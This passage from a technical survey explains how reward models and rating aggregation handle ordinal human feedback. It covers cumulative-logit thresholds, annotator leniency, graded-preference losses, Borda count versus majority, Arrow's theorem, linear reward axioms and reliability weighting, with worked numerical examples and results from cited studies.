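Here *s* is the latent score, $\tau_k$ is the threshold between levels *k* and *k* + 1, and σ is the logistic function. The chance of a rating above *k* is then σ(s − τ_k), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a threshold in place of the second item. The chance of exactly *k* is the difference between two neighbouring values:

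$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \sigma(\tau_k - s) - \sigma(\tau_{k-1} - s)$$

With this much noise, annotator 1 gives the item a 4 with probability 0.24 and a 5 with probability 0.38. The 5 is more likely because the top level covers everything above the last threshold, and the noise is large compared with a step of 1.

Nobody observes the scores or the thresholds, so a fitting algorithm estimates both from the ratings. It starts from guesses and adjusts the scores and thresholds together to maximize the product of the probabilities of the ratings annotators gave. How often annotators use each level determines the spacing between thresholds. For example, suppose many annotators share the same thresholds and rate an item with a score of 0. If 10% rate it 1, 20% rate it 2, 40% rate it 3, 20% rate it 4 and 10% rate it 5, the thresholds that reproduce those shares are −2.20, −0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. Level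 3 is therefore 1.69 wide, while levels 2 and 4 are each 1.35 wide.

The steps no longer have to be equal, but their widths depend partly on the assumed shape of the noise, not on the data alone. Level 3 is 26% wider than its neighbours under the logistic curve but 39% wider under the normal curve, which the ordered-probit model uses. Thurstone's scale had the same weakness.

The model also assumes that a higher score shifts all of an item's ratings upwards. Raising *s* by 1 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 2.7. The model can therefore represent one item as better than another, but not as more divisive. If the thresholds are symmetric around 0, an answer with two 1s and two 5s gets the same score as one with four 3s, just as they have the same mean. Representing divisiveness requires an extra parameter for how much opinions of each item vary.

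### What links the annotators' scales

The formula depends only on the difference between a threshold and a score. Suppose one annotator rates only answers that nobody else rates. Adding 1 to the scores of those answers and 1 to that annotator's thresholds leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the answers were good or the annotator was lenient.

Items that both annotators rated link their scales. In the earlier example of answers J, K and L, the lenient annotator gave K a 5 and the strict one gave it a 2, so those two ratings describe the same answer. With enough shared items, a threshold model would rank L above K and K above J, the reverse of their order by mean rating.

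Letting every annotator have separate thresholds requires a lot of data. On a five-point scale it adds four unknowns per person, so someone who rates only three items supplies fewer ratings than unknowns. Giving everyone the same spacing between thresholds, and letting each annotator shift the whole set up or down, adds only one unknown per person. Another option is to assume that annotators' thresholds vary around a common average, which pulls the estimates for people with few ratings towards that average.

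Assumptions can also link annotators who share no items. If a project assigns items at random, an analyst can assume that each batch is about equally good on average, though small batches will often differ by chance. An analyst can also use a model that predicts scores from an item's features, since similar items should get similar scores whoever rated them. Even then, the model attributes any consistent difference between annotators to their thresholds, including real differences in what they perceive.

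### Early models of several annotators

In 2011, Raykar and Yu gave each annotator their own thresholds. In their medical examples, radiologists rate how likely it is that a patient has cancer, and the hidden truth is yes or no. One version of the model assumes that a radiologist's impressions of malignant and benign cases follow two overlapping normal curves, which the thresholds cut into rating levels. Two radiologists can then be equally good at telling the cases apart but give different ratings. To measure skill separately from thresholds, Raykar and Yu used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a malignant case makes a stronger impression than a benign one.

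Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each case is to be malignant and estimating how each radiologist uses the scale. They tested it on 420 colon segments that seven radiologists had each rated from 0 to 10. The combined labels reached areas of 0.88 and 0.93 with two versions of the model, against 0.70 for majority voting. The gain was similar on 75 breast lesions, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Their only baseline was majority voting, which ignores the order of the levels.

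Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) tested their model against the mean in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*. The model gives each annotator a separate noise level and allows for spam, meaning ratings that someone picks at random without looking at the item. But it keeps the assumption of equal steps, because it fixes the thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 for everyone. Separate thresholds for each annotator would have left the scores without a definite scale.

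The task was to recover reference ratings of how relevant a web page is to a search query. The first dataset had about 40,000 ratings on a five-point scale, and the second had about 92,000 on a three-point scale.

| Correlation with the reference ratings | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.664 | 0.359 |
| Threshold model | 0.667 | 0.318 |
| Threshold model with a difficulty for each item | 0.667 | 0.413 |
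| Dawid–Skene | 0.663 | 0.423 |

On the first dataset, the threshold model correlated with the reference ratings barely better than the mean did, though its squared error was 7% lower. On the second, it beat the mean only after the researchers let items differ in difficulty. Its advantage was larger when the researchers simulated spam by adding as many as nine random ratings per item to the first dataset. The mean became much less accurate, while the model gave the spam little weight. Among the versions that allowed for spam, the one with thresholds beat the one that treated ratings as continuous numbers.

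The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, treats the levels as unordered categories and estimates how often each annotator gives each rating to items of each true level, so it can capture personal leniency, which fixed thresholds can't. It had the highest correlation on the second dataset, which may mean that annotators' habits matter more than exactly how a model treats the steps, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

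### How different thresholds help

Differences between annotators' thresholds can also be useful. If everyone had the same thresholds and made no mistakes, two items that fell between the same pair of thresholds would get the same rating from everybody, and more ratings would never separate them.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2026) analyzes how much it helps for users to have different thresholds. In its model, items have scores between 0 and 1, and each user has one threshold and likes every item above it. All users agree on the order of the items and never make mistakes, but nobody knows their thresholds in advance. Suppose four items have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.4 separates the first item from the rest, and a user with a threshold of 0.7 separates the last. Only a user with a threshold between 0.5 and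 0.6 can separate the middle two.

The main result is that a near-perfect ranking of *n* items takes on the order of n² users, and therefore at least that many ratings. Sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n log n judgements. To measure error, Villemaud and colleagues add up how many places each item can move between two rankings that both fit the ratings, in the worst case. If scores and thresholds have the same distribution and there are many more users than items, the expected total for *m* users is about

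$$\frac{2n^2}{m}$$

With 1,000 users, a ranking of 100 items has a total error of about 20 places. With 10,000 users, the error falls to about 2, the same as swapping one pair of neighbouring items. An efficient sorting algorithm would need only about 600 comparisons to sort them.

Near-ties cause the difficulty. A hundred random scores are about 0.01 apart on average, but the closest two are typically only about 0.0001 apart, and only one user in 10,000 has a threshold in that gap. Even for two items, the average number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, because the gap between their scores is sometimes extremely small. If a platform knew the users' thresholds, it could rank n items with n log n ratings by asking only users whose thresholds separate the items.

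Less ambitious goals require far fewer ratings. With as many users as items, about n log n well-chosen ratings are enough to place n items within a fixed distance of their true ranks on average, however large n is. A five-point scale needs only a quarter as many users as a two-point scale, because each user has four thresholds instead of one. The error roughly doubles if nearly all the items are in the top half of the range but the thresholds are spread evenly over all of it.

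The result favours comparisons partly because it assumes people make them without error. The sorting figure requires people to always correctly order two items 0.0001 apart, which no real annotator could do for the anger in a voice or the helpfulness of an answer. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise and disagreement to make ranking from ratings even harder. But noise would also provide some information, because the better of two items would pass the same threshold more often, so even people with identical thresholds could eventually separate them. The theorem describes well what coarse scales lose, but it doesn't predict how many ratings a real project would need.

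### Margins, weights and soft labels

Thresholds can also divide up comparisons that come with a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The ordinary pair loss, −log σ(m), depends only on the preferred answer's lead, *m*. Developers have modified it in three ways to use the grade:

$$\text{Added margin: } -\log \sigma(m - c)$$

$$\text{Weight: } -w \log \sigma(m)$$

$$\text{Soft label: } -p \log \sigma(m) - (1 - p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

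*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists values that developers have tried. The margins come from Meta's Llama 2, the weights from the HelpSteer2 team and the soft labels from Gunter and colleagues. The last column shows the score difference that minimizes the soft-label loss.

| Grade | Margin *c* | Weight *w* | Soft label *p* | Best difference for the soft label |
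|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With an added margin of 3, a preferred answer that leads its rival by 3 has the same loss as a tied answer would without the margin. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. A soft label sets the lead at which training stops pushing the two scores apart. The margin and weighted losses keep falling as the lead grows, so they control only how hard training pushes.

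Someone has to choose all these numbers before training. The values 3, 2 and 1 also bring back equal steps, this time between the grades of a comparison.

### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the steps from the data instead. They apply the cumulative logit model to the difference between two answers' scores, with six thresholds dividing seven grades from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and answer A's score is 2 higher than B's. The model then gives these probabilities:

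| A significantly better | A better | A slightly better | About equal | B better to any degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

In the version that worked best, the thresholds are symmetric around zero, so swapping the two answers only reverses the grade. That leaves three thresholds to learn. The method doesn't assume equal steps, but because all annotators share the same thresholds, it doesn't account for differences between lenient and strict graders.

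Scores and thresholds need a limit on their size. If a model already places every training pair between the right thresholds, each doubling of all the scores and thresholds makes it more confident and lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. The learned scores and thresholds have no natural unit, because a stronger penalty can make them smaller.

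They trained reward models from three language models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answers in which the better one is known. The symmetric version had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations. Overall averages give a clearer picture:

| | Average accuracy over the twelve combinations |
|---|---|
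| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 71.1% |
| Weights | 69.4% |
| Added margins | 69.1% |
| Learned thresholds, alternative loss | 68.0% |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 66.8% |

A gain of about two points is useful, but two of the three threshold methods did worse than simple weights or margins. The researchers also used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

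In a separate test against a reward model that ignored the grades, the symmetric version made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench (282 against 433). When it ranked the wrong answer first, that answer led by an average of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the other model. The difference in leads is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small, and smaller scores shrink any lead without changing the error count.

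Predicting the grades themselves was harder. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. It predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of the training pairs, so a lot of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new pairs. Adding thresholds to reward models that were already trained gave the exact grade at most 16.1% of the time. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted those thresholds to the reward models' own training pairs, where score differences tend to be unusually large. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time.

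The researchers also shifted training labels by one grade to imitate annotators who misjudge the scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean data and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% with shifted labels, even when they shifted every label. They credit this to the thresholds, which can move to compensate for a systematic shift.

### Grades as estimates of popular opinion

Another approach defines each grade as a probability. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, then using 0.75 directly as the label in the soft-label loss. The method's one assumption is that annotators' labels for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer the first answer.

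Suppose that share is 80%. If annotators can only choose a winner, they give a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, for a variance of 0.16. If they can also report a tie, worth 0.5, 60% wins and 40% ties give the same average with a variance of only 0.06. With a further grade worth 0.8, every annotator could give the exact label. Finer grades therefore contain less random noise, and Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers a standard measure of how easily a model can overfit.

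They tested the idea on two small language models and averaged five training runs for each type of label.

| Accuracy on RewardBench | Winner only | Three grades | Five grades | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.7% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 82.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four label types were within half a percentage point of one another. In a second experiment with a fixed number of training pairs, replacing some clear preferences with ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy.

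The researchers generated these labels from an existing reward model's scores rather than collecting them from people, and they did so in a way that made the assumption true. The experiment therefore shows how much the finer grades would help if people used them perfectly.

The proposed guideline also changes the question annotators answer, from how much better an answer is to how many people would prefer it. If everyone finds answer A slightly clearer than answer B, an annotator reporting strength should choose "slightly better", while one following the guideline should choose the strongest grade because the preference is unanimous. Assigning a value such as 0.75 to old labels that recorded strength therefore doesn't make them estimates of popularity.

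### Rating levels inside the reward model

A model can also learn to output rating levels from training data that contain only preferences between answers, without ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and B always gets a 5, A wins with probability 0.6. Training uses only the order of the levels, so replacing 1 to 9 with any other increasing numbers would not change it.

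The model still relies on the distances between levels when it scores an answer, because it averages the level numbers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For A, this gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. If the top levels were closer together, with the 7 relabelled as 5.5, A would average 4.9 and fall behind B. The researchers chose averaging because taking the single most likely level produced many ties and reduced accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%.

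With the same 32-billion-parameter model, switching to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. In a separate test on role-playing conversations, the new method scored 64.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 63.5%, but adding a margin to Bradley–Terry raised its score to 64.2%, so this simpler change provided most of the benefit.

The paper also labels each answer as bad, normal or good, and trains the model to rate bad answers 1 to 3, normal answers 4 to 6 and good answers 7 to 9. Adding these labels raised the role-playing score to 65.4%. Results were mixed on the general benchmarks, where an AI system did most of the labelling.

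### When grades add only noise

*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that discarding the grades, which all these methods assume are informative, can give a better ranking. It compares two simple ways of scoring items from graded comparisons: adding up the grades and counting wins. In the paper's model, counting wins makes fewer errors once there are enough comparisons. Fewer comparisons are needed when items differ more in quality and when the grades vary more.

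The proof depends on the model's assumption that the difference between two items affects which one people pick, but not how strong a preference they then report. People who pick the worse item are therefore as likely to call it "much better" as people who pick the better one. The grades contain no information about which item is better, so summing them only adds noise.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of people prefer A to B, and that "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2. The number of comparisons needed for a given reliability is roughly inversely proportional to the value in the last column.

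| | Mean | Variance | Mean² / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.042 |
| Adding grades, if half of each side says "much better" | 0.3 | 2.41 | 0.037 |
| Adding grades, if half of A's supporters but a quarter of B's say so | 0.4 | 2.04 | 0.078 |

In the second row, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, adding up grades takes about 12% more comparisons than counting wins. In the third row, A's supporters also feel more strongly, and adding up grades takes only about half as many comparisons as counting wins. Threshold models predict something like the third row, because a larger difference in quality makes strong grades for the better item more common.

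Xu and colleagues also tested their claim on film ratings from MovieLens. They treated the difference between one person's ratings of two films as a graded comparison, used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film was better, and checked that choice against the other 30%. Counting wins was significantly more accurate. But the test only scored predictions of which film each remaining person preferred, and the best guess is the film most people prefer. Win counts estimate this directly, so they had an advantage even if the rating differences contained real information about strength of preference.

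Junge and Reisenzein's experiments give some reason to think that grades contain such information, since most students' graded comparisons followed the arithmetic of distances slightly better than chance. A developer can check a particular dataset by looking at pairs that many people have compared, to see whether those who chose the more popular answer also reported stronger preferences. If they did, a model with learned thresholds can use the grades without fixing their sizes in advance; otherwise, counting wins is safer.

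## Combining the rankings of several annotators

Replacing ratings with each annotator's own order removes the effects of leniency, using a wide range of the scale, and uneven steps between scores, but it doesn't make annotators agree. In the emoji benchmark, Kendall's tau between any two annotators' rankings of the eight models was never above 0.07. Producing a single ranking then requires a rule for combining conflicting orders, and the choice of rule can decide which item comes first.

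### Majority, Borda and weighted votes

Suppose five annotators rank three chatbot answers from best to worst. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

*Pairwise majority* ranks the answers in each pair by which one most annotators prefer. A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by five to zero, so the order is A, B, C.

*Borda count* gives an answer one point each time an annotator ranks it above another answer.

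| | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Answer B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B now comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to rank a *Condorcet winner* first, meaning an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A defender of Borda count could reply that two of the five annotators put A last, while nobody put B below second.

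*Reliability-weighted pooling* gives some annotators more influence than others. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, assume that every pair has one true order, which annotator *k* reverses with probability $r_k$. If both orders are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is a vote in which annotator *k* has the weight

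$$w_k = \ln\frac{1 - r_k}{r_k}$$

An annotator who errs on 10% of pairs has a weight of 2.20, and one who errs on 30% has a weight of 0.85. One careful annotator therefore outvotes two of the less careful ones, but not three. Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the true orders from the weighted votes and the items' features, and re-estimating each error rate from how often that annotator disagrees with the estimated orders.

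### When majorities form a cycle

Pairwise majority doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose annotator 1 ranks three items A, B, C, annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A, and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

| Majority preference | Annotators for | Annotator against |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 and 3 | 2 |
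| B over C | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| C over A | 2 and 3 | 1 |

Suppose three annotators rank three items as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them. Borda count ties the items at three points each. A Bradley–Terry fit also gives them equal scores, and so wrongly predicts that every pair will split evenly. Weighting the annotators breaks the cycle only if one of them has at least as much weight as the other two together. Cleaning the data wouldn't help, because no annotator has been careless or inconsistent.

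The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable. With at least two annotators and three items, no rule can do all of the following for every possible set of individual rankings:

1. Produce a collective ranking without cycles.
2. Rank one item above another whenever every annotator does.
3. Order any two items using only the annotators' orders of those two.
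4. Avoid simply copying one annotator's ranking whatever the others think.

Pairwise majority fails the first condition. Borda count fails the third, as the five-annotator panel shows. If nobody had ranked C, A would beat B by three points to two. Including C puts B first, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. A reward model's order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers happened to collect.

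Arrow's theorem still allows some rules to be better than others and some panels to produce no cycle. For example, if an odd number of annotators each have an ideal answer length and, among answers that are all too long or all too short, prefer those closer to it, pairwise majority always gives a ranking. The theorem also has little bearing on tasks with a right answer, where we can judge a rule by how often it finds that answer.

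Arrow's theorem isn't a good reason to go back to averaging ratings either. Averaging avoids the theorem only by treating a point from one annotator as equal to a point from another, which its critics dispute. Under that assumption it appears to meet all four conditions, since the order of two means depends only on the ratings of those two items. But the economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds for numerical ratings if each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

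### What a reward model learns from a divided panel

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a Bradley–Terry model without telling it who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores put items in the same order as Borda count. The reason is a condition that holds at the best fit. For each item *a*,

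$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a, b)$$

where $p(a, b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer *a* to *b*. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually has. Raising an item's score raises its predicted wins, so an item with more actual wins must have a higher score. In the five-annotator panel, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

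Borda count can also disagree with average utility, the mean value people place on an item. In an example from the paper's proofs, three groups of people value three items as follows.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The last row gives each item's average share of wins, counting its comparison with itself as half a win. Average utility and pairwise majority both put A first, but Borda count puts B first. A wins 60% of comparisons against either rival, while B wins 90% against C, which raises B's average above A's. How strongly the first group prefers A has no effect, because a comparison records only which item a person prefers.

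Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two orders agree if people's opinions vary independently around each item's average and the variation has the same distribution for every item. This holds for all but some unusual distributions. The orders are therefore more likely to differ when some items divide people much more than others, as A does here.

The link to Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each item any score. Neither assumption holds for real reward models, so the theorem describes their tendency more than their exact behavior. A chatbot can also produce endless new answers, unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates.

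Pooling comparisons also hides which annotators agreed with each other. Suppose one annotator ranks three items B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied, and A is the compromise because both rank it second. If they had instead ranked the items A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still be tied, but the compromise would be B. The pooled comparisons are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. Recording which annotator made each comparison can preserve the difference, provided each annotator compares enough of the same items.

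Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the five-annotator panel, A's three supporters could falsely rank B last. A would then win with six points, against five for C and four for B.

To test the effect of pooling, the researchers used a dataset in which some labels recorded which of two answers was more helpful and others recorded which was more harmless. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard, so that a reward model couldn't predict the standard from the question. They tested the trained models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

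| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model ranked answers by helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it ranked the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the second. A developer might well want helpfulness to decide ordinary cases and harmlessness to decide dangerous ones. The pooled labels don't specify when each should decide, so the model learned a compromise between them that nobody had chosen.

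### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda count at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers one item to another, the preferred item gets more points. A reward model can violate even this condition when its form limits the scores it can give.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They adapt two conditions from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to rank one answer above another if every annotator does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. They prove that fitting the weights with the logistic loss, the hinge loss or any of a broad family of convex losses violates both conditions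 for some panels of annotators.

A numerical version of their construction shows how. Six answers differ in length and politeness, both measured relative to answer C. Three quarters of people judge an answer by its length plus three times its politeness, and the rest only want answers to be short. The last column comes from fitting the logistic pair loss to everyone's preferences over all 15 pairs.

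| | Length | Politeness | Value to 75% | Value to 25% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, most because it is politer and the rest because it is shorter, but the fitted model ranks C higher. Its weights are about 0.71 for length and 0.08 for politeness, because length alone explains most of the pooled preferences among the other answers. The model also fails majority consistency, since a linear model could have produced the ranking of the 75%, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

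The error is small, since the fitted scores of C and C′ differ by only 0.07, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Large reward models also learn their own features, although the final layer usually computes a linear score from them. But violations probably also occur outside invented panels. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on synthetic and real preference data, violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit does.

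Training on majority labels alone can guarantee majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Their own method, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, first counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the answer with the highest count that can be ranked there, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The method satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality. It needs only the majority and unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from a sample of comparisons.

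Near-copies can also distort an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit. In the five-annotator panel, each extra copy of C would give B five more points and A only three. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make it robust to such near-copies.

### Keeping the trends most annotators share

Another option is to train only on the preferences that most annotators share. The qualitative agreement method does this for emotion traces. In the example below, three annotators trace arousal through a recording, and the numbers are each annotator's average level in each of three segments. A difference of less than 0.15 between segments counts as no change, and the method keeps a trend if at least two annotators agree on it.

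| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 3 | From 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rise | Level | Rise |
| Annotator 2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Level | Fall | Fall |
| Result | | | | Rise | Dropped | Rise |

The model learns that arousal was higher in segments 2 and 3 than in segment 1, but not how segments 2 and 3 compare with each other.

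Keeping only the preferences that at least two thirds of annotators share can still leave a cycle, since each majority in the ABC, BCA, CAB panel has exactly two thirds of the votes. Requiring more than two thirds prevents cycles of three items. Each annotator's ranking contradicts at least one of the three preferences in such a cycle, so the average support for the three can't exceed two thirds. By the same argument, preventing cycles of four items requires more than three quarters.

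Stricter rules leave fewer labels, especially for emotion traces, where annotators often disagree about the size of rises and falls. The method also discards annotator 3's view that arousal fell between segments 1 and 3. This is sensible if annotator 3 was inattentive, but if people hear this recording differently, the model will never learn that difference. Testing the model only on agreed trends would not reveal the omission.

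### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, keep every annotator's comparisons but give them unequal influence. Their method first estimates a score for each item and a precision $\gamma_u$ for each annotator *u*, using the model

$$P(u \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = F(\gamma_u (s_i - s_j))$$

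where *F* is a logistic or normal curve. With a logistic curve and a score difference of 1, an annotator with a precision of 2 picks the better item 88% of the time, and one with a precision of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Xie and colleagues prove that if annotators really differ in this way, estimating their precisions gives less variable scores in large samples than treating everyone alike.

The second step adjusts the scores of a separate predictive model as little as possible to make them fit this ranking. Suppose annotators rank four items W, X, Y, Z from lowest to highest, and the model scores them 2, 5, 3 and 7. The model scores X above Y, but the annotators ranked X below Y, so the method replaces both scores with their average, giving 2, 4, 4 and 7.

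Xie and colleagues tested the method on 490 documents with known reading levels, using 12,728 comparisons from 624 annotators. They trained the predictive model on some of the known levels with noise added.

| | Tau with the true order | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators only, equal weights (Bradley–Terry) | 0.340 | 7.76 |
| Annotators only, weighted by reliability | 0.375 | 8.66 |
| Predictive model only | 0.399 | 29.00 |
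| Both, equal weights | 0.373 | 8.10 |
| Both, weighted by reliability | 0.410 | 8.12 |

Weighting improved the order, but the final gain in tau over the predictive model was only 0.011. Without weighting, correcting the predictive model's scores made their order worse. The weighted rows show the version with the best order. Another method that estimates annotators' reliability, combined with the predictive model, had the lowest squared error, 7.56, but its tau was 0.399, the same as the predictive model's. Each annotator made only about 20 comparisons on average, so the estimates of their reliability must have been rough.

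Weaker judges can be worth keeping even when a right answer exists. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that selecting only the most accurate judges can give less accurate probability estimates than using the whole panel, based on four benchmarks of pairwise judgements by language models and reward models.

### When the dissenter is right

Reliability weighting assumes that an annotator who often disagrees with the consensus is often mistaken. This assumption is reasonable for reading levels. Xie and colleagues limit their method to such cases and attribute disagreement among their annotators to differences in expertise, not subjective preferences.

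A hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows where the assumption fails. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority needs that information to work out how to afford college. They are right that it helps them, and the majority's view is irrelevant to that question.

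Majority and Borda count would both favour leaving the grant out, but Gupta and Narayanan's weights could do more damage. Suppose eight high-income and two low-income students judge 20 pairs of answers. The two groups disagree on the ten pairs about paying for college and agree on the other ten. If the majority's preferences determine the estimated true orders, the low-income students appear to be wrong half the time. Each gets a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so their votes stop counting on every topic, including those where they agreed with the majority. If 15 of the 20 pairs were about paying for college, their apparent error rate would be 75% and their weight −1.10. The algorithm would then count their preference for an answer as evidence against it. Xie and colleagues' model requires precision to be positive, so it would tend to ignore these students instead of reversing their votes.

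A developer can look for this problem before weighting the annotators. If dissenters give the same answers when asked again, and agree with one another, they are probably not choosing at random. They could still have misread the instructions in the same way, so it also helps to ask for their reasons.

### Predicting the spread of judgements

A model can also learn how annotators' opinions are split instead of a single order. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to output the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second of two answers. Such a model can represent the ABC cycle by assigning a probability of two thirds to each majority preference, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can do.

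A model can learn what share of people prefer an answer even if each pair is labeled by only one person. Suppose 70% of people prefer the second answer. The model outputs a probability *p* that a person prefers it and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the sampled person preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. An output of 0.7 receives 0.79 on average, while an output of 1 receives 0.70. The average reward is highest when the model outputs the true share.

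The researchers compared two ways of dividing about 50,000 labels among pairs. Training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave a squared error of 0.076 for the predicted shares, compared with 0.097 for 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The two also used different training methods, so the number of labels per pair may not explain the whole difference. The labels came from Google's Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas, which may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

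For ratings, a model can predict the share of annotators who will choose each level. *Human-Residual Steering* does this with a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. The method reads the probabilities the model gives to each rating and learns a small correction to its internal state at one layer, which changes those probabilities. Training uses the *ranked probability score*, which for each individual rating *y* is

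$$\sum_{k} (F(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k])^2$$

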